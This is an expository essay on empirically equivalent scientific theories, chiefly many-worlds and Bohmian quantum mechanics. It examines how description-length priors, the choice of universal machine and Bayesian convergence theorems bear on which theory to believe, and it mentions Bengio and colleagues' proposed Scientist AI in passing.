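# Observationally equivalent theories and the choice of description language

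## What it means for two theories to predict the same observations

Many-worlds quantum mechanics and Bohmian mechanics are a standard example of theories that make the same predictions but disagree about what exists. In the many-worlds account, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), the universe has a single quantum state, the wave function, which always changes by one law, the Schrödinger equation. When an experiment has several possible results, each occurs in its own world, and the people in that world see only that result. In the Bohmian account, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohmian Mechanics*, there is one world, whose particles have definite positions at every moment, and the wave function determines their motion through an additional law, the guiding equation. Each experiment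 has one result, fixed in advance by the wave function and the particles' starting positions.

When a physicist fires electrons one at a time at a plate with two slits, the spots on the screen behind it build up into stripes. Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds both predict these stripes, but they describe the electrons differently. In Bohmian mechanics, each electron goes through one slit, and its starting position determines which one, whereas in many-worlds the electron has no single path. Tumulka (2017), in *Bohmian Mechanics*, states the general result that observers in a Bohmian universe see outcomes with the same probabilities that the usual rules of quantum mechanics give. *De Broglie-Bohm Quantum Mechanics* (2024) explains that this requires the starting positions to follow the Born rule, by which the squared size of the wave function gives the probability of finding a particle at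 a place. Some physicists doubt that the match is complete even then. If it is, no experiment will ever favour one account over the other, and it becomes unclear what a person should believe about the electron's path, or whether there is anything there to have beliefs about.

### Quine's criterion and van Fraassen's

Two theories are observationally equivalent when they give every possible sequence of observations the same probability. Philosophers usually use the term "empirically equivalent", for which they have two older definitions. *On Empirical Equivalence and Duality* (De Haro, 2020) compares them.

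In the 1970s, W. V. Quine defined observational equivalence in terms of the sentences that theories imply. His definition uses observation conditionals, which are if-then sentences that link observable circumstances to an observable result, such as "if a beam of electrons meets two slits, stripes appear on the screen." Two theories are equivalent under this definition when they imply the same observation conditionals about the past, present and future, including those about places and times that nobody can reach.

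Bas van Fraassen defines empirical equivalence by comparing the models of two theories. A model is one complete way for things to be that satisfies a theory's laws, such as a full history of a solar system under Newton's laws. Some parts of a model, such as the changing distances between the planets, are candidates for representing what people observe, and van Fraassen calls these its empirical substructures. Two theories are equivalent when every model of each theory has a partner among the other's models with isomorphic empirical substructures, meaning that the substructures match part for part and relation for relation.

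Two theories' predictions can be isomorphic without being identical, and De Haro gives an example where the difference matters. The Ising model is a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, with an energy that depends on whether neighbours line up. The Kramers-Wannier duality is a mathematical map that matches quantities in the grid at high temperature to quantities in the grid at low temperature. On De Haro's deliberately liberal reading of van Fraassen, theories connected by such a map are empirically equivalent. On Quine's criterion, taken at face value, they are not, because they imply different sentences about temperature. De Haro then reconciles the two criteria by reinterpreting one of the theories. But for anyone who wants to know which theory the evidence supports, Quine's stricter criterion seems right, because a thermometer could distinguish the hot grid from the cold one.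 To predict the same observations, two theories have to predict the same readings, even if a map can translate one theory's readings into the other's.

Quine's conditionals need loosening for quantum theories, which usually give the probability of a result rather than imply that it will happen. Each conditional becomes "if someone performs this experiment, that result has probability *p*", and equivalent theories have the same *p* in every conditional, for long runs of experiments as well as single ones.

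A theory needs more than its laws to make numerical predictions about observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's many-worlds entry divides that theory into a law for the quantum state and a prescription that connects the quantum state with experience. The Schrödinger equation alone does not explain why anyone sees a definite result, and the probabilities come from a further postulate, which weights each world by the squared size of its part of the wave function. Without the prescription, many-worlds has no observational predictions to compare with those of Bohm's theory. A comparison therefore always includes each theory's laws, its connection to experience, and whatever assumptions about instruments the predictions need.

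The definition also leaves open whether we have equally good reason to believe both theories. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, warns against defining equivalent theories as "equally well supported", because that is a separate and disputed claim. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that one of two equivalent theories could have better support, for instance because it follows from a more general theory that has succeeded elsewhere. In Bayesian terms, such support would have to appear in the prior or in a larger body of data. Tulodziecki also requires that the rivals contradict each other, since otherwise they might be variants of the same theory. One of the views below denies that many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics contradict each other.

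### Agreement so far, agreement for one observer, agreement for good

People say that two theories "fit the same data" and mean quite different things by it.

Two theories may predict the same observations only in the sense that both fit the data so far. The particle and wave theories of light both explained refraction, and according to Tulodziecki, they remained equivalent in this sense for almost a hundred years. That ended when the white spot experiment found a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, as the wave theory predicted. The philosopher Larry Sklar called this kind of equivalence "transient". It is extremely common. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph, and although the next point rules out infinitely many of them, infinitely many remain. But any two of these curves differ somewhere, and a measurement there will distinguish them.

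"The same observations" may mean all the data that one observer could gather. General relativity permits model universes with different overall shapes that no observer inside them could tell apart, even one who lived for ever, because she would only have evidence from regions whose signals can reach her location. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* takes this example from the philosopher John Earman. A record pooled from everywhere might distinguish the universes, if anyone could compile one. Quine's clause about unreachable places and times in effect keeps such cases from automatically counting as full equivalence.

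Saying that two theories predict the same observations may also mean that they agree on all possible data, from anyone, anywhere, at any time. Newton saw that his laws lead to the same observable motions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moves at a constant velocity. Earman found this example rather dull, because both versions contain the same kinds of things, and offered a better one. Newtonian gravity can be treated as a force that pulls bodies off their straight paths, or replaced by a curved spacetime with no such force, and the predicted orbits are exactly the same.

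Only agreement on all possible data is permanent. A person's judgement that two theories agree in this way can still change, because new instruments enlarge what people can observe and new background assumptions change what a theory predicts. Laudan and Leplin make this point, and it survives the usual replies. For quantum mechanics, according to the many-worlds entry, David Wallace and Lev Vaidman agree that *realistic* experiments cannot separate many-worlds from Bohmian mechanics, which is a weaker claim than saying that no possible experiment could.

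### Odds, lengths and machines

By Bayes's rule, the probability of a theory after the data are in (its posterior) is proportional to its probability beforehand (its prior) times the probability that the theory gives to the data (its likelihood). Write this down for theory A, divide by the same thing for theory B, and the constant of proportionality cancels:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = ( P(A) / P(B) ) × ( P(data | A) / P(data | B) )

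The posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be two-headed or fair. If three tosses give three heads, the odds that it is two-headed rise to 8 to 1, because a fair coin gives three heads only one time in eight. For observationally equivalent theories, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the data, so the posterior odds always equal the prior odds.

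One popular way to set prior odds is to favor shorter theories. The description-length prior gives a theory of *L* bits the weight 2 to the power −*L*, so each extra bit halves the weight, and a theory of 100 bits starts out 1,024 times as probable as one of 110. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) base the AI system they propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on this prior. They trace it to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work and regard it as a form of Occam's razor. *L* has to count the bits needed to state the whole theory, including its hidden particle paths or unseen worlds. If *L* were only the length of the shortest program that prints the predictions, two equivalent theories would automatically get equal weight, because the same program would serve for both.

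Counting bits requires a language with exact rules. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of that language an important question and leave it open. The usual choice is a computer, so a description is a program and the machine determines what each string of bits means. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program if it has a suitable interpreter, just as a laptop can run 1980s console games with an emulator. There are infinitely many universal machines, and each defines a description language.

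The interpreter limits how much a theory's length can differ between two such languages. If a theory takes *n* bits on the console, and the emulator takes *c* bits on the laptop, then about *n* + *c* bits are enough to state the theory on the laptop. The length of the shortest program for something is its Kolmogorov complexity. Scorzato (2012), in *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science*, recalls the standard result that this quantity is defined only up to a constant that depends on the language. The constant does not grow with the theory, but it may be too large to ignore when two theories have similar lengths.

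### Asking about things that nobody records

A world model is a set of theories, with their probabilities, from which a system answers questions. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, which they call Scientist AI, one component produces theories and weights them by their posteriors, and another, the inference machine, turns the weighted theories into answers. It is not supposed to pick the best theory and go with that. The probability of a statement S is an average over all of them:

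P(S | data) = the sum, over every theory T, of P(T | data) × P(S | T, data)

Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum over all of them. For example, if the question is whether it is raining, given that the grass is wet, the answer has to account for snow, sleet, and the chance that someone turned on the sprinklers.

Someone could have checked for rain by looking out of the window. A latent statement is a statement about the world whose truth is never among the recorded observations. Tulodziecki mentions the motive for a crime and the cause of a headache, either of which may remain unknown after a thorough inquiry. People constantly ask about such statements because what they ought to do depends on the answer. A doctor treats the cause of a headache and uses the patient's report of pain only as a clue to it. Bengio and colleagues have a related reason for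 averaging over explanations. If two explanations fit the data equally well and an action is harmful under only one of them, they want the system to report a probability of harm that reflects both rather than rely entirely on one.

Data usually help us judge latent statements. For example, a bank record can be evidence about a motive because rival accounts of the crime give that record different probabilities, so observing it changes how probable each account is. The hard cases are latent statements on which observationally equivalent theories differ. Suppose a world model contains only Bohmian mechanics, where "each electron followed a single definite path" is true, and many-worlds, where it is false. At even prior odds, the model gives the statement a probability of one half. If the prior makes many-worlds 1,024 times as probable, the probability is about 0.001, and with the odds reversed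 it is about 0.999. Sending more electrons through the slits would not change any of these probabilities, because both theories predict the same observations.

### Three views of what to say about the path

Some hold that the shorter theory is more probable, so the description-length prior gives a real answer about the path. The many-worlds entry has an informal argument of this kind, that many-worlds is more economical because Bohmian mechanics adds particle trajectories and the laws that govern them. Others hold that the theories do not really differ, and that "many worlds" and "one world with hidden paths" are two ways of stating the same content. A third group holds that the question is undetermined, meaning that its answer would still depend on the prior after all possible data, and that anyone writing an honest report has to say so.

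The view that the theories do not differ denies that there is any fact about the path for a theory to get right or wrong, while its two rivals accept that there is one. Anyone who denies it has to explain how a theory with countless other copies of the reader can have the same content as a theory with none. Anyone who accepts it has to decide whether brevity is a sign of truth. Tulodziecki describes a long dispute over this question, in which some philosophers count simplicity and other "theoretical virtues" as reasons to believe a theory, and others count them only as reasons to find it convenient. The choice of machine also matters to this dispute. If the two theories ranked in the same order under every reasonable description language, it would be much harder to call the question undetermined. If the order depended on which reasonable language was used, anyone appealing to length would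 first have to argue for one of the languages.

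## Why evidence leaves the odds unchanged and the language sets them

The effect of evidence is easiest to follow in bits. One bit of log-odds is a doubling, so odds of 8 to 1 are 3 bits, and multiplying by a likelihood ratio becomes adding a number of bits. For theories A and B, each new observation changes the total like this:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log₂ ( P(observation | A, earlier data) / P(observation | B, earlier data) )

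If A and B are observationally equivalent, they assign the same probability to each observation given the earlier ones, because that probability is the probability of the sequence including the new observation divided by the probability of the sequence before it. The ratio of A's probability to B's is therefore 1 and its logarithm is 0, so even a million observations add nothing to the log odds. A physicist can't change this by choosing her experiments cleverly. Her next choice can depend on all her results so far, but given those results she is just as likely to make it if A is true as if B is, so the probability of her choice cancels too.

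The log-odds therefore stay at their prior value, which under the description-length prior depends on the language. Suppose that in language 1, A takes 100 bits and B takes 110. A is 10 bits shorter, so it is 1,024 times as probable as B, or about 99.9% probable if there are no other theories to consider. In language 2, A takes 112 bits and B takes 104. B is now 8 bits shorter, so it is 256 times as probable as A, and the probability of A is about 0.4%. Two physicists who use these languages will have odds that differ by a factor of 262,144 however much data they collect, even if they agree on all the data and on the rule that turns lengths into probabilities.

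Theory C makes different predictions from A, so data can shift the odds between them. C also takes 110 bits in language 1, so it starts 10 bits behind, but it is true and gains an average of 0.1 bit on A per observation. Tosses of a coin that lands heads 68% of the time give about this rate if C is the theory that the coin has this bias and A is the theory that it is fair. Each head moves the log-odds about 0.44 bits towards C, and each tail moves them about 0.64 bits back. After 100 tosses C has, on average, drawn level, though luck can easily make this happen fifty tosses earlier or later. After 200, C is typically about a thousand times as probable as A. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule for independent observations, which is that the true theory's expected gain over a rival per observation equals the Kullback-Leibler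 divergence between them. This divergence measures how far apart their predictions are, and it is zero only when the predictions coincide.

A less convenient language would only delay C. If it put C 30 bits behind, C would need about 300 tosses to catch up. But no number of observations improves B's odds against A, so B can never make up an initial deficit.

### How far apart two languages can be

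Any two universal machines can emulate each other. Write L1(T) and L2(T) for the lengths of a theory T in the two languages, c1 for the length of an interpreter that lets machine 1 read language 2, and c2 for the length of one that lets machine 2 read language 1. Then for every theory,

L1(T) ≤ L2(T) + c1 and L2(T) ≤ L1(T) + c2

This is the invariance theorem. Because the same constants hold for every theory, people credit Kolmogorov complexity with a kind of objectivity.

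The theorem is less reassuring about a pair of theories. The log-odds of A over B are the length of B minus the length of A, and going from language 2 to language 1 changes them by

[ L1(B) − L2(B) ] + [ L2(A) − L1(A) ] ≤ c1 + c2

So the log-odds can shift by up to the sum of the two interpreter lengths, because B may get longer while A gets shorter. In the example, B is 6 bits longer in language 1 and A is 12 bits longer in language 2, which makes a shift of 18 bits. Interpreters of 6 and 12 bits would be enough to allow this, and an interpreter for any programming language in real use is far longer. If each interpreter took 500 bits, the theorem would allow a shift of up to 1,000 bits. A particular pair of theories may shift by less, but a limit of 1,000 bits is not much use to someone comparing a theory of 100 bits with one of 110.

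People often cite the theorem as a reason not to worry about the choice of language, and for long sequences of data they are partly right. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that if you fix two machines and look at longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per symbol disappears, because a constant divided by a growing length goes to zero. But if you fix the sequence and then choose the machines, the difference "can be literally anything". The comparison of A with B is of this second kind. The statements of the two theories don't get longer as the data grow, so the constant never becomes negligible.

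One way to handle the constants is to make only claims that don't depend on them. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate a theory called Algorithmic Idealism, in which a universal machine determines the chance that an observer passes from one state to another. In their formulation, a statistical claim of the theory must hold for every choice of machine. That rule would exclude a statement such as "A is 1,024 times as probable as B."

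### A machine for any ranking

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that for any string, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1 bit. Choosing the machine in the same way can reverse the ranking of A and B.

If A takes 100 bits on a universal machine U and B takes 110, we can make B the shorter one by building a machine V that reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 0, V prints the statement of B and stops. If the bit is 1, V runs the rest of the program exactly as U would. V is universal because any program for U works on V with a 1 in front of it. On V, B takes 1 bit and A takes 101, so the odds are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 for B.

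A longer list of theories needs a longer table. The programs 01, 001, 0001 and so on can each print one theory, in any order the builder chooses. Putting enough 1s in front of U's old programs ensures that none of them prints a listed theory with a shorter program than the table does. This method can reverse any finite ranking. No machine can reverse an infinite ranking, because only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so the theory that originally came first cannot come after all the others.

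V is an extreme case because it has B built into it, so an interpreter for V in U's language has to contain a description of B. Rathmanner and Hutter call such a machine absurdly biased and regard the result as a philosophical nuisance. They want a "natural" machine instead, though they admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of one. But turning odds of 1,024 to 1 for A into odds in favour of B takes a shift of just over 10 bits, and two languages could differ by that much without anybody having built a theory into either of them.

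The language may also be no more basic than the prior. Sterkenburg points out that code lengths correspond to probabilities, with shorter codes for higher probabilities. Calling something simple relative to a code is therefore much like calling it probable relative to a distribution, and picking a language does not avoid picking a prior. For Solomonoff's priors over observations, there is an exact result that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing the weights in a mixture.

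Averaging over languages instead of choosing one still leaves a choice to make, because the odds then depend on the weight given to each language. With equal weight on languages 1 and 2, the averaged prior favours A by about 16 to 1. With 1% of the weight on language 1 and 99% on language 2, it favours B by about 6 to 1. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a similar general result: averaging Solomonoff's prior over all universal machines gives the same class of priors as using single machines. It also cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that any policy is optimal for some choice of universal machine, so the choice of machine can affect what an agent does as well as what it believes.

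### Why the predictions come out the same

Anyone who only wants predictions can ignore how the probability divides between A and B. In the mixture that Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses, the probability of a data sequence x is a sum over theories, in which each theory contributes its weight times the probability that it gives to x. A and B give x the same probability p(x), so their two terms combine:

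w(A) × p(x) + w(B) × p(x) = ( w(A) + w(B) ) × p(x)

Only the total weight appears. Whether A has 99.9% of it or 0.4% makes no difference to any forecast.

The combined weight of A and B varies with the language. It is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in language 1 and 2⁻¹⁰⁴ in language 2, so against a third theory with the same length in both languages, the pair would start about 16 times worse off in language 2. But this matters very little in the long run. Suppose a forecaster loses 1 bit for giving probability one half to what then happens, 3 bits for giving it one eighth, and so on. Sterkenburg proves that the mixture's total loss never exceeds that of any theory in it by more than the number of bits in that theory's weight. If we count A and B as one theory, that limit is about 100 bits in language 1 and 104 in language 2, however many observations anyone makes. The worse language therefore raises the limit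 by only about 4 bits. For a question on which A and B give opposite answers, such as whether an electron followed a single path, the same choice of language can move the probability of an answer from 0.999 to 0.004.

Hutter writes that in Bayesian learning, models and probability measures are the same objects. In his set-up, A and B would be one theory listed twice. He mostly cares about prediction rather than finding the right model, and this does no harm to prediction.

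### What the convergence theorems need

The standard Bayesian reply to worries about priors is that people with different priors come to agree once they have enough data. Several theorems make this precise.

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that if someone draws a theory at random from your prior and generates endless data from it, your posterior will, with probability 1, concentrate on the theory she drew. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) lists the assumptions, including that different parameters give different distributions over the data, which statisticians call identifiability. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses the same assumption to show that two agents with different priors come to agree on the true parameter, unless one of them starts out certain of a wrong value. A and B fail the assumption because they are different theories with the same distribution.

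*Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) connects Doob's theorem with a property called uniform orthogonality. Roughly, this property requires that the infinite data records can be sorted into separate piles, one for each theory, so that a record from any theory is certain to be in that theory's pile. A and B don't meet this requirement, because any pile that is certain to contain the records from A is also certain to contain those from B. The sorting also fails in an example from the paper where the observations are independent but do not all follow the same distribution. The paper recovers a theorem of Doob's kind for that example by adding an assumption about the points at which the experimenter measures, but no choice of measurements would do the same for A and B.

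Statisticians often work with models that are not identifiable. For example, if someone models people's heights as a mixture of two bell curves, swapping the labels "curve 1" and "curve 2" changes the parameters but none of the predictions. *Consistency of mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2022) collapses the model so that relabelled versions count as one, then applies Doob's theorem. The data can then show what the two curves are, but never which of them is number 1. This doesn't matter, because the numbering has no meaning. To treat A and B the same way, someone would first have to believe that the difference between them has no meaning either.

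Identifiability also matters in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, which derives limits on the probability that an AI's action will cause harm. Its Proposition 3.1 concerns a countable set of theories and independent observations from one of them. If the true theory has nonzero prior probability, its posterior almost surely goes to 1. Bengio and colleagues state that this assumes all the theories are distinct as probability measures. They also explain that if the true theory is missing from the set, the combined posterior of the theories whose predictions come closest to the truth goes to 1 instead. Observationally equivalent theories can be grouped in a similar way. If A is true, the data will drive the combined probability of A and B to 1. The odds between them will stay at 1,024 to 1, or at 1 to 256, which matters for estimates of harm if A and B differ on what is harmful.

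David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem does not require identifiability. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies it to priors over infinite sequences of observations. Suppose every event with positive probability under prior p also has positive probability under prior q. Then someone who holds p should be certain that, as data come in, the largest difference between the two priors' probabilities for any event will shrink to zero. Solomonoff priors from two universal machines satisfy this condition because, by the invariance theorem, each stays within a constant factor of the other.

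Neth gives a simple example of the disagreements that this removes. An endless string of zeros has a shorter program than ten zeros followed by ones on a "natural" machine, but a longer one on a "gruesome" machine. The name comes from "grue", Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if someone has already observed them and blue otherwise. People who use different machines may disagree about the eleventh digit, but they can settle the disagreement by looking at it.

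Every event in this theorem is a set of observation sequences. "The eleventh digit is 1" is such an event, and so is "the spots on the screen will go on forming stripes". "B is true" is not, because the same sequences could occur if A were true. If the two physicists consider only A and B, then on the first day they already agree about every future observation. So there is no disagreement for the theorem to remove, yet their odds still differ by a factor of 262,144.

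In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a theorem that does cover theoretical statements. Under its conditions, the probability of a true statement almost surely goes to 1. One condition is that any two possible worlds the language can describe differ in some piece of evidence. But a world in which A is true and a matching world in which B is true can agree on all the evidence, so this condition can fail.

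Rathmanner and Hutter appeal to convergence when they write that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. They add that we can lengthen a short sequence by putting our background knowledge, perhaps even all of science, in front of it. If this knowledge consists of observations, adding it doesn't change the odds between A and B. Rathmanner and Hutter also suggest giving the background knowledge to the machine as an extra input when we measure the length of each theory. They consider the two methods nearly equivalent, but the methods may differ for A and B. If the background knowledge contains most of the mathematics that B needs and little of what A needs, B becomes shorter relative to A, and the odds change. But the knowledge has then in effect become part of the description language, and somebody has to argue that it belongs there.

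Even agreement about predictions is less secure than these results suggest. No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior, so anyone using it needs a computable approximation, and Neth argues that convergence may then fail. For any computable prior, one can write a program that calculates the prior's forecast for each digit and prints the digit with the lower probability. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that the prior gives probability zero to the endless sequence this program prints. Two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, and the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then no longer applies. Nielsen and Stewart later showed that such priors have some chance of moving towards complete disagreement when updated on the same data. This problem concerns theories that data can distinguish and arises only because computers are limited, whereas the problem with A and B would remain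 even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

### Two graphs that only seem equivalent

Two theories can allow exactly the same set of probability distributions without being observationally equivalent. For example, if X and Y can each be 0 or 1, one causal graph might have an arrow from X to Y and another an arrow from Y to X. With the right parameters, either graph can fit any joint distribution of X and Y. But neither graph gives the data a probability until it has a prior over its parameters, so a table of X and Y values can favour one graph over the other, depending on the priors.

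Suppose (X, Y) is (0, 0) in the first of two cases and (0, 1) in the second. The graph from X to Y has three blanks: the frequency of X = 0, the frequency of Y = 0 when X is 0, and the frequency of Y = 0 when X is 1. Each has a uniform prior, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability that X is 0 both times is then the average of θ² for θ from 0 to 1, which is 1/3. Given that X is 0 both times, the probability that Y is first 0 and then 1 is the average of θ(1 − θ), which is 1/6. The graph from Y to X has the same blanks with X and Y exchanged. In this graph, the probability that Y is first 0 and then 1 is 1/6. Each value of Y occurs only once, so the probability that X is 0 is 1/2 in each case.

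| Prior over the numbers | X → Y | Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on each blank separately | 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18 | 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/24 |
| One uniform prior on the joint table | 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20 | 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20 |

With uniform priors on the blanks, two observations favour the arrow from X to Y by 4 to 3. The other row of the table uses a single prior over the four possible combinations of X and Y, a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which treats every way of dividing the probability among them as equally likely. The first observation then has probability 1/4, and the second, a combination that has not yet come up, has probability 1/5. If we derive the priors for both graphs from this distribution, both graphs give the data a probability of 1/20.

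Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering (2013), in *Learning Bayesian Networks*, call this property score equivalence, meaning that graphs that make the same independence claims get the same score on any data. They note that uniform priors on the separate blanks violate it, and they build a score that satisfies it by deriving every prior from one joint distribution. *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* (2013) proves that several other common scores also have the property, including maximum likelihood, which compares only how well each graph can fit the data. Requiring equal treatment of equivalent graphs can be quite restrictive. Combined with some assumptions about independence and positive probabilities, it forces the joint prior to be a Dirichlet distribution, according to a companion to the first paper with the same main title, *Learning Bayesian Networks*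 (2013).

The 4-to-3 preference comes from the uniform priors on the blanks. If the arrow goes from X to Y, these priors make every frequency of X equally likely, but the overall frequency of Y is a weighted average of two uniform numbers, so it tends to fall nearer the middle. A lopsided X with an evenly split Y therefore fits the arrow from X to Y better. As data accumulate, the likelihood ratio settles at y(1 − y) / x(1 − x), where x and y are the true frequencies of X = 0 and Y = 0. This follows from the change-of-variables formula that Heckerman and colleagues give. If X is 0 in 90% of cases and Y in half of them, the ratio is about 2.8 to 1. The advantage therefore stops at about 1.5 bits, whereas theory C's advantage over A keeps growing by 0.1 bit per toss.

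Whether the preference is a mistake depends on what the arrows mean. In what Heckerman and colleagues call a belief network, arrows only encode which variables are independent of which, so the two graphs are the same hypothesis and giving them different scores is an error. In a causal network, an arrow from X to Y also means that X causes Y. The two graphs are then different hypotheses, and Heckerman and colleagues do not require equal scores. If someone puts uniform priors on the blanks in both causal hypotheses, the resulting theories give the same data different probabilities, and Bayes's rule gives odds of 4 to 3. Those theories are not observationally equivalent, even though the graphs allow the same distributions.

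Causal hypotheses can also disagree about what happens when someone intervenes. If smoking causes lung cancer, quitting lowers the risk, but if a gene causes both the cancer and the wish to smoke, quitting makes no difference. Heckerman and colleagues use this example to explain why causal knowledge is stronger than knowledge of which variables are independent. So even if the priors on the blanks come from one joint distribution, the two causal graphs agree only about data collected by watching. They would count as observationally equivalent only if they also agreed about every experiment in which someone sets X or Y.

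## The view that the shorter theory is more probable

Two theories can fit every possible observation equally well without deserving equal belief. For example, one theory says that species evolved over billions of years, and another says that a creator made the world last Tuesday, complete with fossils, genomes and memories, exactly as evolution would have left it. No observation can favour one over the other, but hardly anyone finds them equally credible. The creator theory is longer, because it has to include the whole of evolutionary history to determine where the fossils go, as well as a creator.

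Physicists also reject needless additions. Scorzato describes a family of rivals to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, that fit the measurements as precisely as it does. The only known way to state many of them is to start with Einstein's or Newton's theory and add to it, and physicists regard most of them as clearly worse. He also notes that someone could explain away every strange temperature reading by assuming that the thermometer happened to fail each time, but each reading would need a separate assumption.

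Someone who would rather not judge theories by their length still needs a prior, and that prior can't give every theory the same probability. For any theory A and any whole number *n*, we can make a new theory by adding to A that every electron has the undetectable label *n*. All of these theories predict the same observations as A. If A has a probability of 1%, at most 99 of the others can be as probable as A, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. So all but finitely many of the labelled theories must be less probable than A. This holds for every description language and every prior that gives A a nonzero probability.

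This is probably the best argument for the view, but it doesn't stop anyone from ranking a theory with one favourite label above A. Penalising each addition also doesn't make it improbable that some addition is true. If each of 1,024 labels makes a theory 10 bits longer than A, then A is 1,024 times as probable as any one of the labelled theories but only as probable as all of them together.

### Counting the lines of code

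Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, applied this kind of reasoning to quantum mechanics in his essay *Decoherence is Simple*. Decoherence is the process by which the parts of a wave function that correspond to different results stop affecting each other. Yudkowsky uses the word for the many-worlds account, in which all those parts continue to exist. He argues against collapse, the idea that at a measurement the wave function stops following the Schrödinger equation and jumps to a single result.

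Yudkowsky claims that many-worlds is strictly simpler than collapse, and that anyone could check this by writing the two hypotheses as computer programs and counting the lines. The many-worlds program only applies the Schrödinger equation. The collapse program needs the same code, plus code to determine when a collapse happens, select the surviving result and delete the rest.

*Decoherence is Simple* starts from the complaint that many-worlds multiplies entities, since it has vast numbers of worlds where one might do. If length is what matters, the complaint rests on confusing a program's size with the memory it uses. A program that prints every whole number is far shorter than one that prints a particular thousand-digit number picked at random, although it prints much more. One reader thanked Yudkowsky in a comment for showing that Occam's razor applies to a system's rules, not to the entities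 in it.

Other supporters of many-worlds, such as the physicist David Deutsch, compare it with Copernican astronomy, which also enlarged people's picture of the universe. They think both follow from applying Occam's razor to observed facts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the comparison in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*. One difference is that astronomers eventually checked Copernicus's picture with telescopes, so its success can't show that brevity is a good guide where no check is possible.

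Yudkowsky also argues that it can be reasonable to believe in things we will never detect. Suppose a spaceship flies so far away that its light can no longer reach us because the universe is expanding. We still believe the ship exists, because the laws that have worked so far imply that it does, and we would need an extra law to make it vanish. This is persuasive, but people on board would have evidence that the ship is still there. The hypotheses that the ship still exists and that it has vanished agree only about what we can observe from here, so they are not observationally equivalent in the full sense.

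The evidence that simplicity works has a similar gap. Yudkowsky appeals to the experience of statisticians and AI researchers, who have tried different definitions of simplicity to see which produce programs that predict well. That experience supports using simplicity to make predictions, but it can't support using it to choose between two theories with identical predictions, because a program that always chose the longer one would have predicted just as well.

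Some collapse theories also make predictions that differ from those of many-worlds and that experiments may be able to test, so Bohmian mechanics is a cleaner example. Its program has the same code for the wave function as many-worlds, plus the guiding equation and a rule for the particles' starting positions. The guiding equation has about twenty symbols, or 100 bits at five bits a symbol, so this equation alone would make many-worlds about 10³⁰ times as probable.

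Logic alone doesn't make the shorter theory more probable. A claim with an extra condition is never more probable than the claim without it, so "the wave function obeys the Schrödinger equation and particles obey the guiding equation" can't be more probable than "the wave function obeys the Schrödinger equation", whatever the language. But as another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay explained, many-worlds also includes the supposition that the fundamental laws contain nothing else. Each theory therefore adds a further claim to the part they share, and logic doesn't determine which addition is more probable. To favour many-worlds, a prior has to assign a lower probability to the guiding equation than to "nothing else".

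### What the program has to print

People have to agree on what the programs should output before they can compare their lengths. A many-worlds program that computes the whole wave function outputs a description of every world at once, but a physicist's notebook contains one series of results. Solomonoff's method compares programs by the probability they assign to such a record. To predict the notebook, the many-worlds program needs further code that finds the separate worlds in the wave function, picks one, finds the physicist in it and reads what she wrote. If she searches the output for her own world herself, the program's length leaves out the bits needed for that step.

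Some of this code length is the same for every theory. Suppose she makes 1,000 measurements, each with two equally likely results. In the many-worlds theory, picking out her world takes 1,000 bits, one for each result. A collapse theory gives her record a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so specifying the record also takes 1,000 bits. In Bohmian mechanics, the starting positions determine the results, and the positions that lead to her record have a total probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which again adds 1,000 bits. These bits cancel, so the comparison depends on the rest of the code.

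| Theory | Laws | From the laws to the notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Many-worlds | Schrödinger equation | Find the worlds, weight them by squared size, pick one, read the notebook |
| Collapse | Schrödinger equation, rule for when and how collapse happens | Read the notebook in the state that survives |
| Bohmian mechanics | Schrödinger equation, guiding equation, rule for starting positions | Read the notebook from the particles' positions |

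Finding the worlds, weighting them and picking one is much like what the collapse rule does. Critics of Yudkowsky's argument conclude that the many-worlds program also has a collapse rule, in the code that connects the theory with observations. To use invented numbers, if the collapse rule takes 60 bits, many-worlds is 10 bits shorter when the code for picking a world takes 50 bits and 10 bits longer when it takes 70. The argument that the collapse program is obviously the many-worlds program with lines added no longer works, because each program has lines that the other lacks.

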